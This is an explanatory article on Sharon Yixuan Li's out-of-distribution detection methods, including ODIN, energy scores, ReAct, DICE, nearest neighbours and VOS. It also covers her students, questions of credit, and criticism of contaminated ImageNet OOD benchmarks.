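# Sharon Yixuan Li's influence on out-of-distribution detection, and the criticism of that research

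## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how do Sharon Li's methods work?

Sharon Yixuan Li is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. She joined in 2020, after a PhD at Cornell, two years at Facebook (now Meta) and a postdoctoral position at Stanford. Much of her research concerns out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of getting a model to recognise inputs unlike its training data. She told the university's L&S Magazine in 2024 that a model should "abstain from making a prediction when it encounters something new".

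An ordinary image classifier trained on ten classes assigns every picture to one of those ten, even if the picture belongs to none of them. This causes no trouble as long as test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In her statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Sharon Li* page, Li calls the assumption that they do the closed-world assumption, and objects that it rarely holds once a model is in use. *Making AI safe and reliable* (Li, 2021), an essay for general readers, gives the example of a medical system that meets a patient with a disease it wasn't trained on. The system will still pick a disease from its list, possibly with high confidence.

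### The task and how researchers measure it

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data; for an image classifier, that means pictures showing one of the trained classes. OOD inputs come from some other distribution, and in most tests they show none of the trained classes. A detector gives each input x a score S(x), higher for more familiar inputs, and applies one rule:

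accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ; flag x as OOD if S(x) < λ.

Researchers usually set the threshold λ so that 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs pass, which requires no out-of-distribution examples. Methods differ mostly in their choice of the score S. Many of Li's methods are post-hoc, meaning they compute S from an already trained network without retraining it.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines two kinds of distribution shift: semantic shift, in which classes absent from training appear, and covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the labels does not. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a photograph of a horse is a semantic shift, and a pencil drawing of a cat is a covariate shift. The detector should flag the horse because none of the trained classes is correct for it. The drawing does have a correct label, "cat", and whether a detector should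 flag it depends on what the user wants. OOD detection research has mostly concerned semantic shift. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it as the focus of many detection tasks, and Li's papers typically test on images whose classes do not overlap with the trained ones.

All of these papers report two metrics, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. If 650 of 1,000 unfamiliar images pass that threshold, FPR95 is 65%, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, while FPR95 measures it at only one, so a detector can do well on AUROC and poorly on FPR95. For example, one of the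 baselines below has an AUROC of about 91% but still accepts half of the OOD images at the 95% threshold.

### Scores from the classifier's output

A classifier's last layer produces one raw number per class, the logits f₁, …, f_N. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The simplest OOD score is the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability or MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but warned that its value alone means little. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. A threshold can still detect OOD inputs if they score lower than in-distribution inputs, and they tended to. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, MSP distinguished the test images from pictures of scenes with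 an AUROC of 95%.

Li's first contribution started from that baseline. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the softmax score and added two adjustments, under the name ODIN. One divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T).

At T = 1, the exponential exaggerates differences between logits, so confident predictions cluster just below 1 and the score depends almost entirely on the top class's lead over the runner-up. The ODIN experiments went as high as T = 1,000, where the exponents are all close to zero. The exponential is nearly a straight line in that range, and the score falls to just above 1/N. The remaining differences between scores are tiny, but they reflect the top logit's lead over all the others. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty,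 Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Li co-wrote, describes a large temperature as converting the softmax score back into logit space.

ODIN's other adjustment alters the image. Written without the double negative of the original, it is

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

The gradient ∇ₓ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would raise the score, and ODIN moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in that direction. Attackers use the same method in reverse, to lower a network's score for the correct class. Liang and colleagues found that the change can raise the score of ID images more than that of OOD images, which widens the gap between the two groups. The detector then runs the altered image through the network and compares its score with the threshold. ODIN therefore requires a gradient computation and a second pass through the network for each image.

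ODIN's main result, a large improvement for 2017, came from a DenseNet (a type of image network) trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against crops from TinyImageNet, a set of 200 other classes. FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. With a Wide ResNet, another image network, it fell less on the same datasets, from 38.9% to 23.4%.

The team chose T and ε for each OOD dataset by holding out 1,000 of its images and picking the settings that worked best on them. This is a weakness, because people who deploy a classifier don't have a labelled sample of the unknown inputs it will meet. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little, but a follow-up, *Generalized ODIN* (2020), changed the search for ε so that it needs no OOD data. The ODIN paper was also early to report that detection got worse as the ID and OOD images became more statistically similar.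 Researchers now distinguish near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the trained classes, from far-OOD inputs, which plainly do not.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, a defect that no choice of temperature fixes. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits (10, 0, 0) and another the logits (3, −7, −7), which are the first set with 7 subtracted from each. Both images get an MSP of about 0.9999, although the network responded far more strongly to the first.

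The energy score keeps what softmax throws away. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, whose other two authors were John Owens and Li, defined it as

E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T),

usually with T = 1. The sum is the denominator of the softmax, and its logarithm is a smoothed version of the largest logit. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so the detector uses the negative energy, −E(x), as its score. In the example, the negative energies are about 10 and about 3, and a threshold anywhere between them separates the two images. The algebra shows what went wrong with MSP:

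log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ fᵢ(x).

For familiar inputs, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy tends to be low, so adding the two cancels out much of the useful signal. Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 photograph with an OOD picture of a house number. Their softmax scores were 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training lowers the energy of familiar inputs, and that energy corresponds to how probable an input is under the training distribution. That connection is weaker than it sounds, and the case for the score rests mainly on experiments. The training loss depends only on softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change it either, and the loss alone can't determine their overall level. Li (2023), in *A Tutorial on Out-of-Distribution Detection*, acknowledges that energy and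 log-likelihood are connected but not identical.

That experiment used a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and six OOD datasets. On average, energy cut FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, a strong result in 2020 for a score with nothing to tune. Average AUROC improved much less, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and on a set of texture images, AUROC fell from 88.50% to 85.22%.

### Trimming the signal before scoring it

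The energy score uses the logits unchanged. The next two methods are based on explanations of why OOD inputs produce high logits. In both explanations, the problem arises in the step that computes the logits, where the network combines its features (its internal description of the image) into a raw score for each class.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, plotted the average activation of each feature unit in a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet-1k, a dataset with 1,000 classes. For ID images the averages were nearly level across units. For OOD images they were ragged, with a few units firing very strongly. Those spikes feed into the logits and can make the network overconfident. The remedy is to cap every activation at a limit c:

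h̄ᵢ(x) = min(hᵢ(x), c).

The last layer then computes its logits from the capped features, and the detector takes the energy of those logits. Sun and colleagues set c at the 90th percentile of activations on ID data, which for this network was 1.00. An activation of 4 becomes 1, and one of 0.6 stays the same. Since most ID activations are below the limit, capping lowers activations only a little for ID images but much more for OOD images. The paper supports this with a calculation that models activations as bell curves cut off at zero. In this model, the cap lowers the average OOD activation more when OOD activations are more skewed and variable.

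On ImageNet-1k with the ResNet-50, ReAct cut the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets (plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures) from 58.41% with plain energy to 31.43%. ODIN scored 56.48%, and ReAct was the best post-hoc method in the 2021 comparison. On CIFAR-10 the reduction was slight, from 35.60% to 32.91%.

Setting the cap too low makes detection worse. At the 65th percentile, FPR95 rose to 74.62%, higher than with no cap, because the cap had begun to remove some of the signal from familiar images. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise rather than samples from the test sets, which avoids the problem with ODIN's tuning. Capping also lowered the network's classification accuracy from 75.08% to 73.75%, but a user can avoid that loss by classifying each accepted image with its uncapped features.

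*DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) trims the last layer's weights instead. It measures how much each weight contributes to its class on average over ID data, keeps the largest contributors and sets the rest to zero. On the same ImageNet test, DICE lowered energy's 58.41% to 34.75%, and combining DICE with ReAct lowered it to 27.25%.

### Measuring distance between features

A detector can also skip the logits and check whether an input's features lie close to those of the training data. The established method, from Lee and colleagues (2018), fits a Gaussian distribution (a bell-shaped cloud) to the features of each class and measures how far the input is from the nearest centre using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the cloud's shape. How well this works depends on how closely the features follow Gaussian distributions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun,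 Ming and colleagues (2022) ran a statistical test and found that the features did not follow them.

Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. Sun, Ming, Xiaojin Zhu and Li proceed as follows:

1. Run every training image through the network once, take its feature vector φ(x), and scale it to length 1: z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖.
2. Do the same for the new image, which gives z*.
3. Sort the stored vectors by their distance from z*, and read off the distance to the k-th closest, r_k = ‖z* − z₍ₖ₎‖.
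4. Accept the image if −r_k is at or above the threshold, which comes from ID data alone.

For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50. Because the detector uses the distance to the fiftieth neighbour, one odd training image nearby is not enough to make a strange input look familiar. The method is simple, but a naive version performs badly, according to the paper, and the scaling in step 1 is one of the changes that made it work. The detector must store the training features, but existing search software can look up neighbours in milliseconds.

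With a ResNet-18 trained in the usual way on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.15%, against 37.94% for the Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis did better on three of the five OOD datasets but lost overall because it accepted 67.73% and 83.50% of the images in the other two. The nearest-neighbour score was more consistent across datasets. The performance of a distance score depends partly on how the features were trained, and both methods improved greatly with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of images in the same class together. With it, nearest neighbours reached 11.07% and a Mahalanobis-based rival 16.52%. On ImageNet-1k, the nearest-neighbour score's FPR95 was 24.77 percentage points lower than that rival's.

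Maximum Concept Matching (MCM) scores an image by how closely it matches the name of a known class. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) used CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into one shared space, to compare each image with the phrase "this is a photo of a" plus each class name. The score is the largest softmax-scaled similarity. MCM averaged 91.49% AUROC on ImageNet-1k without training on ID images.

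### Training on outliers that nobody had to collect

The scores described so far work with networks trained without outliers. In the energy paper, Liu and colleagues had already tried adding them, fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 network with a penalty for ID images whose energy was too high and outlier images whose energy was too low. Average FPR95 dropped to 3.32%. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and the team first had to remove everything that also appeared in CIFAR. Such a collection may not exist for medical scans or street scenes, and Li lists the difficulty of obtaining one as the main caveat of the approach.

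VOS, for Virtual Outlier Synthesis, makes the outliers up. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, avoided generating fake images, which is hard to do well, and generated fake feature vectors. Each round of training goes like this:

1. Compute the mean feature vector μ_k of each class k, and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. This gives one Gaussian cloud per class, N(μ_k, Σ).
2. Draw random vectors from each cloud and keep only those whose likelihood falls below a small cut-off ε. They lie at the cloud's edge, close enough to the class to be instructive.
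3. Pass these virtual outliers through the last layer to get logits, and compute their energy.
4. Add a term to the training loss that rewards the network for telling real features from virtual ones by their energy.

The last step uses a small learned function φ to turn energy into a probability of being ID, 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E))). After training, the same probability serves as the OOD score.

Du and colleagues designed VOS mainly for object detection, where a network draws boxes around the things in a picture and labels each one. A street scene may contain three familiar cars and one moose, so a single judgment about the whole image is of little use. They trained on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday objects, and took unfamiliar objects from another dataset, MS-COCO, after checking by hand that none belonged to a trained category. FPR95 was 47.53%, compared with 56.89% for the energy score on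 an ordinary detector, and accuracy on the familiar objects held steady. When they trained on driving scenes instead, the lead over the best rival method shrank to about three points. Even at its best, this version of VOS mistook a large share of the unfamiliar objects for familiar ones, which suggests the task is much harder than telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

VOS also assumes that features form Gaussian clouds, an assumption Sun and colleagues rejected a few months later. In 2023, Li's group addressed this with *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du, Zhu and Li), a version of VOS that generates outliers without assuming any particular shape for the features.

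## How did Li's work shape the field?

Li's first OOD detection algorithms met with doubts about whether the problem was worth solving. According to L&S Magazine, many researchers then were trying to raise accuracy on ImageNet by a few tenths of a percentage point, while Li wanted to know what a classifier would do with an image from outside ImageNet's classes. Her time at Meta, from 2017 to 2019, gave her experience with models in industry and convinced her that she was on the right track. The magazine gives Li's side and doesn't name the doubters, but the field seems to have been small. ODIN's main experiment compared it with one earlier score, MSP, whereas *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, by Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, compared 21 scores in September 2026.

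### Use of the methods by other researchers

Five of those 21 post-hoc scores come from Li's papers or adapt them: Energy, ReAct, DICE, nearest neighbours and a version of MCM for ordinary classifiers. MCM compares an image with the names of the classes, which requires a text encoder. Ordinary classifiers don't have one, so the adapted score compares the image's features with the average features of each class. Rozumnyi and colleagues work at the Czech Technical University in Prague and did not write any of the papers behind these scores, so their choice is better evidence of adoption than a comparison by Li's own group would be. It shows which scores outside researchers think a benchmark should include, but it doesn't show how well the scores perform. ODIN is missing from the list, perhaps because it is slower to compute.

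Energy may be the most widely used of the five, because other methods, including ReAct and DICE, use it as their last step. ASH and SCALE, two later methods from other groups, also alter the activations and then compute an energy-style score. Some researchers have built energy into training too. *Dual Energy-Based Model with Open-World Uncertainty Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, presented at a computer vision conference in 2025, criticises existing methods for relying heavily on empirical estimates of energy. It proposes a classifier with two kinds of output, trained with a single objective that is itself based on energy.

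MCM has had successors too. Let a(x, t) be the similarity between an image x and a name t, after scaling and exponentiation. MCM takes the largest share that any one class name receives:

MCM(x) = max_c a(x, t_c) / Σ_c a(x, t_c).

A later method from another group, NegLabel, adds a long list of names t̂_m that lie far from all the known classes. Its score is the share that goes to the known names together:

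NegLabel(x) = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / (Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, t̂_m)).

Suppose two images both have values of 6, 2 and 2 for three known classes. MCM gives each image a score of 0.6. If the values for the negative names add up to 1 for the first image and 30 for the second, NegLabel gives them scores of 0.91 and 0.25, so a threshold can separate them. Another successor, GL-MCM, applies MCM's formula to patches of the image as well as to the whole image.

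OOD detection has had some use outside computer vision. Du, one of Li's former students, lists a paper in *Nature Communications* that uses it to find transition states, the short-lived shapes a protein passes through as it changes from one stable form to another. The paper shows that the idea can be applied in another field, but it isn't an example of independent adoption because Li and Du are both co-authors.

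L&S Magazine reported in 2024 that errors on a simple image classification task had fallen from 50% to less than 5% in the six years since Li began this research. The magazine doesn't identify the test, but the figures resemble the energy paper's FPR95 results on CIFAR-10, the higher for MSP and the lower for energy with outlier training. If the magazine was referring to results like these, the improvement was measured on a dataset with only ten classes, and most of it required a large collection of outlier images.

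### Students

Three of Li's doctoral students were first authors on the papers that introduced most of the methods above. Li told L&S Magazine that her group had made "a lot more progress than we could have done in the industry", because a university gave it time to study how the systems work.

Yiyou Sun defended his dissertation, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world*, in July 2023 (Sun, 2023). It brings together ReAct, DICE and the nearest-neighbour score. About half of it is on what Sun calls open-world representation learning, in which a system that has flagged unfamiliar inputs could also sort them into new classes and learn those classes. In the acknowledgements, Sun thanks Li for her support when reviewers repeatedly rejected his work, which suggests that the group's papers were not always well received.

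Sun is now a postdoctoral researcher in Dawn Song's group at the University of California, Berkeley, according to a profile by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He studies hallucination, agents and the internal workings of large language models. He is also the first-listed contributor to *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tests AI agents on professional work. The team collected 1,490 tasks with the help of more than 250 industry experts and published only 150 of them, since developers could otherwise train on the test.

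Yifei Ming finished in May 2024. The first part of *Towards Reliable Foundation Models in the Open World* (Ming, 2024) concerns features that lie on a hypersphere, meaning that the network scales them to the same length so that only their direction matters. One training method, CIDER, pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. Unfamiliar inputs tend to land between the classes, so wider gaps make them easier to detect. The second part covers MCM and how fine-tuning a vision-language model for a particular task affects detection. Ming has been a research scientist at Salesforce AI Research since May 2024 and now works mainly on agents that use language models.

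Xuefeng (Sean) Du defended the dissertation *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* in May 2025. Du (2025) starts with VOS and its successors, including Dream-OOD, which uses an image generator to produce whole outlier pictures, whereas VOS produced only feature vectors. It then covers SAL, which needs no invented outliers. SAL uses the many unlabelled inputs that a deployed system collects, some familiar and some not. It first picks out the inputs that are probably unfamiliar and then trains a detector on them.

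The dissertation also applies this two-step approach to language models. HaloScope uses a model's internal representations to estimate which of its unlabelled answers are false, then trains a classifier on those estimates. This is the clearest case of a technique from Li's OOD research carrying over to hallucination, although HaloScope detects untrue outputs rather than the unfamiliar inputs that SAL detects. A language model can give a false answer to a familiar question. Du, now an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University (NTU Singapore, *New Faculty at CCDS (2025)*), still works on reliability in open-world settings.

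Like her students, Li has moved towards language models, and she now describes her research almost entirely in terms of them: how groups of them make decisions, how to detect hallucination and deception, and how to train them after the initial stage. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funds her project on formal confidence guarantees for language models' outputs. The project uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that typically returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. This is difficult for text because the number of possible answers is enormous.

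### Workshops, surveys and conferences

Li was also a founding organiser and program chair of the Workshop on Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning in 2019 and 2020, and she helped organise it again in 2021. It was held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. The workshop gave OOD detection researchers a regular place to present early results and meet others working on the same problem, which matters most when a topic is new. But it also covered topics beyond OOD detection, and Li ran it with others.

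The topics of Li's later conference events changed with her research. She lists a 2023 tutorial at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) on the reliability of deep learning in real-world deployment. In 2025 she co-organised a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) on uncertainty and hallucination in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI products.

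Li's surveys are a less visible influence, but they may have done more to shape how newcomers understand the subject. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which she co-wrote, connected four research areas that had studied similar problems under different names. She also co-wrote a 2023 survey of OOD detection for text. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), written with Ming and others, then extended the framework to models that combine images and language. Li, Sun and Du also co-authored OpenOOD, a shared benchmark for comparing detectors, with many others. Li therefore helped set the definitions and tests that researchers use to judge methods, including her own.

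Li is an associate editor of two journals, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data*, and has been an area chair at several major conferences, overseeing the review of a batch of papers. In 2026 she was a program chair of ICML and one of ten editors of the conference volume, *Proceedings of the 43rd International Conference on Machine Learning* (Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, 2026). These positions show that other researchers trust her judgment, but they are weak evidence of influence on OOD detection in particular, because a program chair is responsible for papers from all of machine learning.

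### Awards and the question of credit

In 2023 MIT Technology Review named Li its Innovator of the Year. In its profile of her, the magazine called her a pioneer of OOD detection and said she developed "one of the first algorithms" for it in deep neural networks.

The second claim is accurate if it doesn't mean that Li was first. Hendrycks and Gimpel published the MSP baseline a year before ODIN, which modifies it. In a dissertation that Li supervised, Sun lists scoring functions starting with OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2015, followed by MSP and then ODIN. Sun traces the underlying observation, that networks can assign very high confidence to unfamiliar inputs, to work by Nguyen and colleagues, also from 2015. Li didn't originate the problem, but she is a pioneer in the sense that she started working on it early and continued for years.

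The profile gives Li too much of the credit for a theoretical result she shared with others. It says that "Li's theoretical analysis" won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), which examines when a detector can learn the task at all, was one of 13 winners among 10,411 submissions. In *Publications and Preprints*, Li lists six authors, with Zhen Fang first, herself second and Feng Liu last. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has often supervised it.

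Her other conference prize from 2022 was an honourable mention at ICLR for a paper on partial-label learning, where each training example comes with several possible labels and only one is correct. Haobo Wang was the first author. The paper has little to do with OOD detection, so the prize doesn't support a case for Li's influence on this field.

The same convention about author order applies to the methods. Sun was first author of ReAct, DICE and the nearest-neighbour paper, Ming of MCM, and Du of VOS. Li was last author on all five, which is consistent with her supervising one line of research across several students. The energy score fits this pattern less neatly. The paper appeared in October 2020, the year Li joined Wisconsin. Its first author, Liu, was at the University of California, San Diego, and two others were at the University of California, Davis. It would be misleading to call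 the energy score a product of Li's Wisconsin lab, because she was the only author from Wisconsin.

MIT Technology Review also makes the strongest claim about use in industry. After describing Li's early algorithm, it says that Google has "since" formed a team to build OOD detection into the company's products. The magazine names no team or product and doesn't say that her work caused the decision. Google has supported Li's research with a grant in 2022 and a faculty award in 2025, so people at the company evidently know and value it. Neither the funding nor the magazine's profile shows that any Google product uses one of her scores.

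## Do the standard benchmarks still measure progress?

In its 2024 profile of Li, L&S Magazine reported that error fell from 50% to less than 5% on the task of deciding whether an image shows a cat, a dog or a truck. All three are CIFAR-10 classes, which supports the guess that the figures come from tests like those in the energy paper. The improvement was real, but the photographs were 32 by 32 pixels, and many of the OOD images in such tests, like house numbers and textures, look nothing like the classes the model was trained on. Once error is that low, it is hard to use the test to show that one method is better than another.

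### From small images to ImageNet

By 2022, scores on several small-image tests were close to the maximum. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, noted benchmark scores above 99% and saw little value in going from 99.2% to 99.4%. Other tests were easy because resizing had left obvious artifacts in the images. The ODIN paper had used resized versions of TinyImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes, and a detector could flag those images by their artifacts without picking up anything about their classes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) left both resized sets out of *OpenOOD v1.5* because the artifacts make detection trivial.

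Li's group had already started testing on larger images. Huang and Li (2021) argued in *MOS* that methods developed on CIFAR would not simply transfer to problems with many classes. They trained a network on random selections of ImageNet-1k classes, with 700 images per class, and tested MSP each time. FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. More classes give an unfamiliar image more chances to resemble one of them, which may explain much of the increase.

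Huang and Li then assembled four OOD test sets for ImageNet-1k. They took 10,000 images of 110 kinds of plant from iNaturalist, a database of species photographs, and 10,000 images in 50 categories from each of two scene collections, SUN and Places. They used all of Textures as the fourth set. They picked the plant and scene categories by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet-1k's 1,000 classes. ReAct and DICE reported their ImageNet results on these four sets, and the benchmark became a standard large-scale test.

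The paper also proposed a detector, the Minimum Others Score or MOS. It sorts the trained classes into eight groups, such as animals and plants, and adds a class called "others" to each group. A dog should get a low probability of "others" in the animal group, whereas an unfamiliar image should get a high one in every group. The score is

S(x) = −minₖ pₖ(others | x),

where k runs over the groups. MOS requires retraining the network's last layer. Its average FPR95 was 39.97%, against 71.03% for energy and 54.30% for the best rival.

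### Trained classes in the OOD images

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked through 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet-1k, except SUN. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any ImageNet-1k class, even in the background. By that rule, 59.5% of the Places images were in-distribution, compared with 25.6% for Textures and 2.5% for the iNaturalist plants.

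Some of the overlap was in the categories themselves. Huang and Li had kept the Places categories "hayfield" and "cornfield", although ImageNet-1k has classes for hay and corn. In other images, an object from an ImageNet-1k class appeared by chance, such as a plane in a picture of the sky. Most criticisms of OOD benchmarks concern the whole field, but this one applies to Li directly, because she and Huang chose the Places categories. They also chose the iNaturalist plants, which were the cleanest set that Bitterwolf and colleagues examined.

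Contamination makes good detectors look worse than they are. One contaminated photograph shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer, a strong type of image network, recognised the pole, which is a trained class, and its confidence passed the threshold, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, had low confidence and was marked correct for flagging the image. On Places, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of familiar images would also accept about 95% of the contaminated ones, which gives an FPR95 of about 57%. MOS had a lower FPR95 on that set, 49.54%, so it appeared to do better than a perfect detector.

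Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by removing the contaminated images. On Species, a set of wildlife photographs, the vision transformer's FPR95 fell by 25.6 points with MSP and by 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was the stronger score and improved more, so contamination had made its lead look smaller than it was. The researchers concluded that many detectors work better than previously thought.

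The 59.5% contamination figure depends on a strict rule, which counts an image as familiar if a trained class appears anywhere in it. One test image counts as familiar because it shows oranges, a trained class, behind a flying fox. Some users would still want a detector to flag it, since the flying fox belongs to no trained class. A looser rule would find less contamination, though categories like "hayfield" would still have the problem.

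As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Results by class show where detectors still fail. The best combination of network and score accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, probably because sea lions are a trained class, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

### A test made from ImageNet's own errors

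Even without contamination, the older sets have become easy for the strongest networks. Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k to be harder. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k and left 2,597 of them without a class. Two annotators examined each of those images, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and a list of the trained classes the image most resembled, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They kept an image only if they could agree on a specific label outside the 1,000 classes, which left 655 images of 522 different things. One is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Because the unfamiliar images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, a detector can't rely much on differences in source or style.

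The team ran 21 post-hoc scores on eight supervised networks. The table below shows results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight, with whichever score did best on each set. The contamination figures are from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who also supplied the cleaned samples.

| OOD dataset | Images showing a trained class | Best FPR95, full set | Best FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
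| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | none, by design | 65.0% | – |

The error rate on the iNaturalist plants is already down to 1.2%, which leaves almost no improvement to measure. On Places, the rate falls from 25.3% to 9.2% after cleaning, although the cleaned sample has only 153 images. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the best scoring method still accepted 65.0% of the unfamiliar images.

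Better networks probably account for much of the progress on the older sets. With a ResNet50, the best of the 21 scores accepted 31.4% of the iNaturalist plants, while the best score for each of the other seven networks accepted at most 1.7%. Those seven had all been trained on larger image collections before being adapted to ImageNet-1k. The collections may have included some of the supposedly unfamiliar classes, which could give the networks an advantage. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for such an advantage in networks first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet, and found no clear sign of one.

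The 655 images behind the 65.0% had already misled ImageNet's human labellers, and 358 of them show a close relative of the class on the original label, such as a different breed of dog. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often detectors fail in ordinary use, but the images do leave room to measure improvement. The set is small, but sampling error is less than 4 points either way, far too little to explain the gap between 65.0% and the results on the older sets.

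A hard test is useful only if the task is possible, and there is evidence that this one is. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models using the correct outside labels as the negative names in NegLabel. FPR95 averaged 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%. This isn't a usable detector, since someone would have to know in advance which unfamiliar classes will appear, but it shows that the models' features contain enough information to separate the images. When a language model instead generated the outside names by listing near relatives of each trained class, the best model's FPR95 was about 51%. MCM, which uses no outside names, averaged 79.7% across the eight models.

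### Why the winner keeps changing

The same experiments show how much a ranking depends on the network. The table below compares MSP with four scores from Li's papers on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC, in per cent.

| Score | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 / 71.8 | 78.0 / 73.7 | 78.3 / 75.5 |
| Energy | 88.9 / 71.5 | 70.8 / 71.6 | 74.5 / 78.3 |
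| ReAct | 96.9 / 54.5 | 71.1 / 72.8 | 78.5 / 76.2 |
| DICE | 88.4 / 66.0 | 94.4 / 45.6 | 97.3 / 47.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.5 / 54.1 | 81.4 / 71.6 | 83.5 / 69.5 |

On ResNet50, MSP, the 2016 baseline, beats all four of the later scores. ReAct's FPR95 is above 95%, which is worse than random guessing. On ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, energy beats MSP by about 7 points on FPR95, and ReAct is close behind. The two metrics disagree there too, because MSP has the higher AUROC. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, DICE has an AUROC below 50%, so it tends to score unfamiliar images as more familiar than images from the trained classes.

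ReAct's poor result is surprising because the method did so well on a ResNet-50 in 2021. The harder images or a difference in how the two networks were trained could explain the reversal. Either way, success on one ResNet-50 did not guarantee success on another test with the same architecture.

As early as 2021, *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues) found that none of three detection methods, MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance, was consistently the best across 16 pairs of small-image datasets, with the same network and training procedure throughout. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the network was trained on all the data, but on only 3 when it was trained on a tenth of it. Tajwar and colleagues presented the work at the 2021 workshop on uncertainty and robustness that Li helped organise.

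Tajwar and colleagues used two toy examples to show that careless experiments aren't the only cause of the inconsistency. In the first, the unfamiliar points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the classes. A classifier is very confident about such points, so MSP gets an AUROC of 0%, while a distance score gets 100%. In the second, the unfamiliar points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray training points. MSP gets 100%, but the distance score gets 32.5% because of the stray points. Neither kind of score is better in general, because each measures something different. Tajwar and colleagues suggested that researchers look for narrower problems on which one method reliably performs best.

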